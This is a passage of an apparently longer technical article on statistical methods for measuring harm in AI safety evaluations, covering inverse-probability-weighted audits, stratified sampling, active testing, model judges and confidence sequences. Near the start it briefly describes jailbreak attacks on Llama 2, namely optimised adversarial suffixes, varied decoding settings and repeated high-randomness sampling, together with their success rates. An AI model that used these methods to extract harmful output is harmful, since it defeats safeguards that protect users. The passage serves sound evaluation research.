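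Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution were too low 72% of the time. The forecasts assume that users send the same kinds of queries as those in the test.

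Forecasts also require a random sample of queries. If an evaluator screened 10,000 queries and tested the 100 that looked most dangerous, the highest value might represent one query in 10,000. Treating the 100 as a random sample would make it look like one in 100, and the forecast would be too high. Even a screen that is good at finding dangerous queries can therefore make it impossible to tell how common they are. If the screen had dropped the most dangerous queries, the forecast could be too low.

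### One attempt or many

Attack success rates can also make it hard to tell an ordinary case from a worst case. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, had a success rate of 31%. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 89%.

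The experimenters generated one response per request for Greedy Coordinate Gradient and 392 for Generation Exploitation. They used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking of the 392, and counted the attack as successful if a judge found that response harmful. The 31% is therefore the success rate of a single attempt, while the 89% is close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 98%.

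Neither rate determines the other, because the relationship between them depends on how success varies between requests. The table compares three hypothetical models.

| Model | One attempt | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A: every request succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | Nearly 100% |
| B: a fifth of requests always succeed, the rest never do | 20% | 20% |
| C: every request succeeds 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |

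Model C looks much safer than model B if users try once, and much less safe if they try 50 times. Evaluators can use the rate for one attempt to assess ordinary use and the rate for many attempts to assess the risk from a determined attacker. Comparing one model's rate for a single attempt with another's rate for 50 doesn't show which model is safer in either case.

Repeated attempts can account for much of an attack's apparent strength. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, using a setting that makes responses highly random. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of the same model and requests, the best of 17 specialised attacks reached 88%, also counting the best of about 50 attempts, and many of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and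 88% doesn't reliably measure what the best attack adds.

A judge's errors can make equally safe models look different, even with the same number of attempts. Suppose that half of each of two models' responses are harmful and that the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If it flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured success rate is 46%. If it flags 90% of the second model's harmful responses and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.

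The choice of requests also matters. The 160 requests included some that most people would not consider harmful, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many of those successes may have been reasonable answers to harmless questions.

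## How can a screened evaluation give an unbiased rate?

A screened evaluation can give an unbiased rate of harm if the screen gives every output a known, nonzero chance of human review. Each reviewed output is then weighted by the inverse of that chance, so an output with a one in twenty chance counts as twenty. A poor screen makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

### Inverse-probability weighting

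Let yᵢ be 1 if output i is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Let πᵢ be its inclusion probability, and let Rᵢ be 1 if people review it and 0 if they don't. The estimated number of harmful outputs is

Σ Rᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ,

summed over all outputs. Unreviewed outputs contribute zero, so nobody needs to know whether they are harmful. Rᵢ equals πᵢ on average, so the average contribution of output i is πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ, and the whole sum averages Σyᵢ, the true number. Dividing by the number of outputs gives the rate. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a paper from 1952.

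This proof doesn't depend on how good the screen is. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, apply the same weights to human audits guided by model judges. Their method doesn't assume that the judges are unbiased, calibrated or independent, and the probabilities can depend on earlier verdicts. But the evaluator has to set each output's probability before seeing its verdict, and then select outputs at random using those probabilities. The proof fails if a harmful output has a probability of zero, because that output can never contribute to the estimate. Ordinary screening gives every output it discards a probability of zero.

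The screen does affect precision. If chance decides separately for each output, the variance of the estimate is

Σ yᵢ (1 − πᵢ) / πᵢ.

A harmful output that is certain to be reviewed adds 0 to this sum, one with a 5% chance of review adds 19, and one with a 0.1% chance adds 999. A good screen keeps the variance low by giving most harmful outputs a high chance of review.

The medical correction for verification bias uses similar arithmetic, but it is valid only if the verified cases are typical. In a screened evaluation, random selection makes the verified cases typical on average.

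### Auditing 500 discards

In the running example, suppose the developer reviews all 575 survivors, 80 of which are harmful, and also audits a random sample of 500 of the 9,425 discards. Each survivor counts once, and each audited discard stands for 9,425/500 = 18.85 discards. On average, the audit finds 1.06 harmful outputs, which stand for about 20 among all the discards. Adding the 80 from the survivors gives an expected total of 100, the correct number.

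The standard error of this total is about 19. Reading 1,075 outputs chosen at random from the whole pool would take the same effort and also give 100 on average, but with a standard error of about 29. Random sampling would need about 2,170 outputs to match the screened design's standard error.

The next table keeps the number of flagged outputs at 575 and the audit at 500, and changes only the quality of the screen.

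| Screen's recall | Harmful outputs among the discards | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 100 | 9 |
| 80% | 20 | 100 | 19 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 30 |
| 5.75% (flags at random) | About 94 | 100 | 41 |

The estimate is right on average in every row. With the worst screen, however, the developer would do better to sample at random, because more than half of the reading goes to less than 6% of the outputs for no benefit.

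Even with the original screen, a single audit can give a misleading estimate because each harmful output it finds raises the estimated total by 18.85.

| Harmful outputs found in the audit | Chance | Estimated total | Implied recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34% | 80 | 100% |
| 1 | 38% | 99 | 81% |
| 2 | 20% | 118 | 68% |
| 3 or more | 9% | 137 or more | 59% or less |

About a third of the time, the audit finds no harmful outputs among the discards it checks. The usual estimate of the standard error is then zero, because it depends on the variation among those discards. A developer who trusted that estimate would report exactly 80 harmful outputs and conclude that the screen had missed none.

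A safer approach is to work out how many harmful discards the audit could have missed. If there were 54, a random sample of 500 would miss them all just over 5% of the time. An audit that finds none therefore still allows for up to 54 harmful discards at 95% confidence, so the screen's recall could be as low as 60%. A common shortcut, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the sample size to get an upper limit on the rate, which here gives 57 harmful discards.

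A larger audit helps, but slowly. The developer would have to audit about 1,725 discards to halve the standard error.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the verdicts alone establish from what random sampling adds. If the audit finds one harmful discard, the developer has confirmed 81 harmful outputs and left 8,925 unread. From the verdicts alone, the true total could be anywhere from 81 to 9,006. Random sampling cannot rule out the high totals, but it makes them extremely unlikely.

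### Stratified sampling by the screen's score

The example uses only whether the screen flagged an output, but most screens also produce a score. In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides the outputs into bands by score, called strata, and reviews a random sample from each. If stratum j has Nⱼ outputs and reviewers find kⱼ harmful ones among the nⱼ they read, the estimated total is

Σ Nⱼ kⱼ / nⱼ.

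Suppose 1,425 of the discards scored just below the threshold and contain 15 of the 20 missed cases, while the other 8,000 contain the remaining five. Auditing 200 from the first group and 300 from the second lowers the standard error from 19 to 15 with no extra reading.

*Neyman allocation* is the most precise way to divide a fixed amount of reading among strata. It makes nⱼ proportional to Nⱼ × √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), where pⱼ is the rate of harm in the stratum, so strata that are large or mix harmful and harmless outputs get more reviews. For the original two groups, it would assign 338 reviews to the survivors and 737 to the discards, with a standard error of 17. About 33 of the flagged harmful outputs would then go unread, so a developer who also wants to find and fix failures may prefer to read every survivor and accept a standard error of 19.

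Neyman allocation requires the rate of harm in each stratum, which the evaluator doesn't yet know. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, estimate these rates from a small pilot sample of each stratum. They argue that the "accuracy" of automated moderation, which the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report, should mean precision and recall. Their test data were about 1.7 million online comments, 5.9% of them toxic. A simple keyword filter classified nearly 95% correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones.

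To estimate the filter's recall, the researchers had to estimate what fraction of the comments it let through were toxic. The true rate was 4.1%, and estimating it to within a fifth of its value would take about 2,250 labels under the usual formula for random sampling. Stratifying by a trained classifier's scores reduced the labelling by up to half, although the worst choices of strata and sample sizes saved nothing. The researchers recommend strata with equal numbers of comments and a pilot that doesn't use too much of the budget. With many strata, the pilot alone can require more labels than the estimate does.

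Taking equal samples from every stratum can give a larger error than not stratifying at all. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence, then simulated audits of 200 answers. The true accuracy was 80.5%. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points with equal samples and 2.5 points with samples proportional to stratum size, while a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Most answers fell into a few confidence levels, so equal sampling used many labels on groups that hardly affected the overall accuracy. The estimates had almost no bias under either plan, even though many of the models in the study were badly overconfident.

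Stratification can also handle outputs that someone has reason to suspect. In the earlier example, users complained about 60 of the discards, 15 of which were harmful. The developer can make those 60 a separate stratum, review them all, and audit 440 of the other 9,365 discards. The 15 harmful outputs count once each. The developer still reads 1,075 outputs in total, but the standard error falls to about 10. The developer has to finalize the list of complaints before drawing the audit sample, because moving an output into that stratum after reading it would change its weight.

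### Pinterest's daily measurements

Pinterest uses scores to steer sampling on a much larger scale. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the company has run daily for more than a year. It estimates what share of all views on a given day went to content that broke a particular policy. Each item gets a sampling weight

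w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε),

where C is its number of views that day and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect the sampling, and the small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. New items without a score get a typical one, so they can enter the sample too.

An item's probability p of being the next draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The estimated prevalence is

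Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p),

summed over the sampled items, where Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Y comes from a separate multimodal language model that reads the policy and examines the item. The risk score never serves as a label. Because the estimate is a ratio of two estimates, it can have a slight bias in small samples, which disappears as the sample grows.

Pinterest normally sets ν and γ to 1. The views then cancel out of C/p, and each sampled item counts in proportion to 1/(s + ε), which offsets the oversampling of risky items. For example, an item with a score of 0.01 counts about 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

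Using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so the public evidence about bias comes from a simulation of 300,000 items. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated risk score less accurate, the confidence intervals became 27% wider, and with an even worse score they became 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true prevalence in both cases.

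They also varied γ, which sets how strongly the sampling depends on the score. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the intervals 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed them by about another 15%. At γ = 4, however, they were 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. Sampling at that setting rarely selects items with low scores, so the few violations it finds among them have very large weights.

### Active testing

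The methods so far set the sampling plan in one or two steps. *Active testing* chooses outputs one at a time and can use the results so far to choose the next one. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Active Testing* (2021) to estimate a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, when labels are expensive. A surrogate predicts the loss on every unlabelled example, and the method samples examples with large predicted losses more often.

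Suppose the pool has N examples and the budget allows M labels. Let q be the probability that the method picks a particular example at step m, out of those that remain. The *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE, multiplies that example's loss by

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

and averages the results over the M labelled examples. If every remaining example is equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1), so v is 1 and the estimate is an ordinary average. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 labels, an example picked with twice that probability gets a weight of 0.55 at the first step and 0.5 at the last. One picked with half that probability gets 1.9 or 2.

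Ideally, the sampling probabilities would be proportional to the true losses, and a single label would then give the exact average. The true losses aren't known in advance, so the number of labels saved depends on how well the surrogate predicts them. Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on two simpler image datasets, and about half as many on a harder one. Without the weights, the estimates overstated the model's loss because the method samples difficult examples more often.

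A surrogate that resembles the model under test can make the same mistakes. In one experiment, choosing examples by the tested neural network's own uncertainty worked worse than random sampling. The best surrogate was a random forest, which is a quite different kind of model and needs less compute.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of active testing that needs less computation. The original method retrains the surrogate as labels arrive, which is slow for a language model. The new version instead puts a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and never updates the surrogate. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 worked as a surrogate for testing the 70-billion-parameter version. Across four text classification tasks, the method typically reduced the squared estimation error by 32% compared with random sampling.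 Because squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, random sampling would need about 50% more labels to match this.

The method failed in one case, when the larger model was the surrogate on a dataset of film review sentences. Berrada and colleagues traced the failure to mistakes in the dataset. Of the 136 examples on which the tested model had the largest losses, 67% had the wrong label, and the failure disappeared when they removed all 136. The surrogate probably predicted with high confidence that the tested model would be right on these examples, so each had a tiny chance of being selected. If one was selected, its wrong label would produce a large loss, and that small chance would give the loss a large weight.

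Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, use cheap predictions in the estimate as well as in the sampling. Let ℓ be an example's true loss, ℓ̃ the loss calculated from a predicted label, and R̃ the average of ℓ̃ over the whole pool. They apply the LURE weights to

ℓ − λ(ℓ̃ − R̃)

instead of to ℓ. The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so it adds no bias for any fixed λ, however bad the predictions are. If the predictions are informative, the term cancels part of the random error. With the best λ, the variance falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two weighted estimates, one based on true losses and the other on predicted losses. A correlation of 0.8 would remove 64% of the variance. Estimating λ from the same labels introduces a small bias that fades as the labels accumulate.

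In tests on four tabular datasets and two image datasets, this method nearly always had the smallest error once it had more than a few labels. On the image datasets, random sampling beat ordinary LURE because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues did not test language models or rare harms, so the size of the gain in a safety evaluation is unknown.

### Splitting a budget between two raters

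An evaluator may also have to decide how much of the budget to spend on a cheap rater and how much on a costly one. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate the best split. Every output gets a cheap rating G, and some also get a costly rating H, with probability π. The estimate is the average over all outputs of

G + R(H − G)/π,

where R is 1 if the output got the costly rating and 0 otherwise. The cheap ratings provide a first estimate, and the weighted differences correct its bias.

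If every output has the same chance of a costly rating, the best value is

π = √( (c/C) × E / (V − E) ),

where c and C are the costs of the two ratings, E is the average squared difference between them, and V is the variance of the costly rating. For example, suppose that a model judge costs 1% as much as a person and disagrees with people on 10% of outputs, half of which are harmful. V is then 0.25 and E is 0.1, so people should rate about 8% of the outputs. This plan costs half as much as using people alone for the same precision.

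If the cheap rater is more reliable on some outputs than on others, π should be proportional to its typical error on each kind of output, up to a maximum of 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this rule on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Estimating GPT-4's win rate to within about 5 percentage points took roughly 40% of the budget that the costly rater alone would have required. However, their costly rater was another language model, and they took the rule's settings from comparisons of other models. When they learned the settings from 200 initial labels instead, the gains were smaller, including on a question-answering dataset with human labels. Varying π often added little to the best fixed π, because the cheap rater estimated its own uncertainty poorly.

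Cheap ratings are much less useful as predictions when harm is rare. In the running example, V is only 0.0099, while E is 0.0515 because the screen disagrees with the reviewers on 515 of the 10,000 outputs. When E exceeds V, the formula of Angelopoulos and colleagues has no solution, and the best plan is to give every sampled output the costly rating. If the developer reviews 1,075 random outputs and still uses the screen's flags as G, the estimate is unbiased, but its standard error is 64, compared with 29 without the flags. Replacing each flag with the actual rate of harm in its group, 13.9% or 0.2%, lowers the standard error to 27. Most of this screen's benefit comes from using it to choose which outputs reviewers read, which gave a standard error of 19 with the same amount of reading.

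Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same two-stage design to plan studies. A model judge rates everything, people rate a subsample, and the variance formula gives the number of human ratings needed. Kim recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly.

Some evaluators instead use human labels to measure the judge's error rates, then correct its rate of positive verdicts. If that rate is q, and the judge has recall r and false positive rate f, the corrected rate is (q − f)/(r − f). This often takes more human labels than a direct audit. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a judge and a tested model on text questions, and the correction needed fewer labels in only six. It never needed fewer on questions with images. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, its verdicts were right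 84% of the time, but the correction needed four times as many human labels as a direct audit for the same precision.

Using error rates measured on different outputs can cause large bias here too. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated four AI agents whose work differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. Correcting all four with the same error rates left one agent's estimated success rate off by 24.5 percentage points on average, and produced the correct ranking in none of 250 trials. With weighted random audits, the average error for every agent stayed below 0.3 points. Ameur and colleagues recommend auditing by default when the evaluator can afford human labels, because an audit's validity depends only on a sampling plan that the evaluator controls.

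### Rare harms and large weights

If the sampling plan gives a harmful output a one in 1,000 chance of review, the estimate leaves it out 999 times in 1,000 and counts it as 1,000 harmful outputs the other time. The average is correct, but no single result is close to the truth. Raising the minimum probability of review limits how much any one output can count, but reviewers then have to read more outputs from a group that is nearly all harmless.

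Evaluators who can generate new outputs can also use *importance sampling*. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to queries for which a harmful answer may appear only after 10,000 or more attempts. The method draws answers from a less safe model and weights each one by the tested model's probability of producing it, divided by the less safe model's probability. An answer that the less safe model is 1,000 times as likely to produce counts as a thousandth of an answer. Harmful answers then appear often but have small weights. The less safe model must be able to produce every kind of harmful answer that the tested model can give, because any kind it never produces has an inclusion probability of zero.

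### Wrong verdicts

Weighting multiplies wrong verdicts as well as correct ones. In the audit of 500 discards, reviewers who wrongly judge 2% of harmless outputs to be harmful would produce about ten false alarms. Each counts as 18.85, so they add about 188 to a total that should be 100. A second, independent review of the harmful verdicts would remove most of these errors and take little work, because there are only about a dozen to check. It would not find harmful outputs that the first reviewers judged harmless.

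Dobi and colleagues face the same problem with their model's labels. If 0.1% of views are of violating content, and the model catches 90% of violations but also flags 0.1% of acceptable content, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. They therefore tune the model mainly to avoid false positives. When an estimate rises suddenly, they send the violations that affect it most to human experts before accepting the change. They also have people check a random part of the same weighted sample, so the measured error rates apply to that mix of content.

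### Keeping records and checking early

The evaluator has to record each output's inclusion probability when drawing the sample, because it may be impossible to reconstruct after thresholds change or developers retrain the classifier. Reviewers also skip outputs that are confusing or unpleasant, so those outputs had a lower chance of review than the recorded one. Good records also let evaluators reuse a sample. Pinterest stores the weights and a breakdown of the views for every sampled item, so it can calculate separate rates by country or content age without drawing new samples.

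Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the evaluator chose the sample size in advance. But a team may check the results every day and stop when the interval looks narrow enough or the rate looks acceptable. A 95% interval has about a 5% chance of missing the true value at any one check, but a much higher chance of missing it at least once over many checks. Stopping when the rate looks good also selects for lucky errors, as picking the best survivor does.

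A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often the evaluator checks. Ameur and colleagues compared confidence sequences with ordinary intervals in 200 simulated audits, checking after each of 3,000 tasks. The ordinary intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits, against 99.5% for the confidence sequences. The confidence sequences were wider, so evaluators who want the freedom to stop early need more labels to reach the same precision. Better use of model judges can reduce the number of human labels needed. In Gao and colleagues' tests on human preferences between chatbots, their method needed about 870 human labels to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide, while the best existing method needed about 1,100.

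The guarantee applies to a fixed model and a stable supply of tasks. If the developer updates the model halfway through the audit, there is no longer a single true rate to estimate.

### The worst case

Weighting can estimate how many outputs exceed a given level of harm, but it can't show how harmful the worst one is if nobody reads it. In the example, a discarded harmful output has a 5.3% chance of being audited. The corrections for a single winner don't help either, because they adjust a score that someone has measured.

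An audit can still reveal a kind of harm that the screen misses. In the earlier case of ten unusually severe outputs, the screen caught one on average. If the other nine are among the discards, an audit of 500 has a 39% chance of finding at least one of them. That output would count as 18.85 in the estimated total and show the developer what the screen had been missing.
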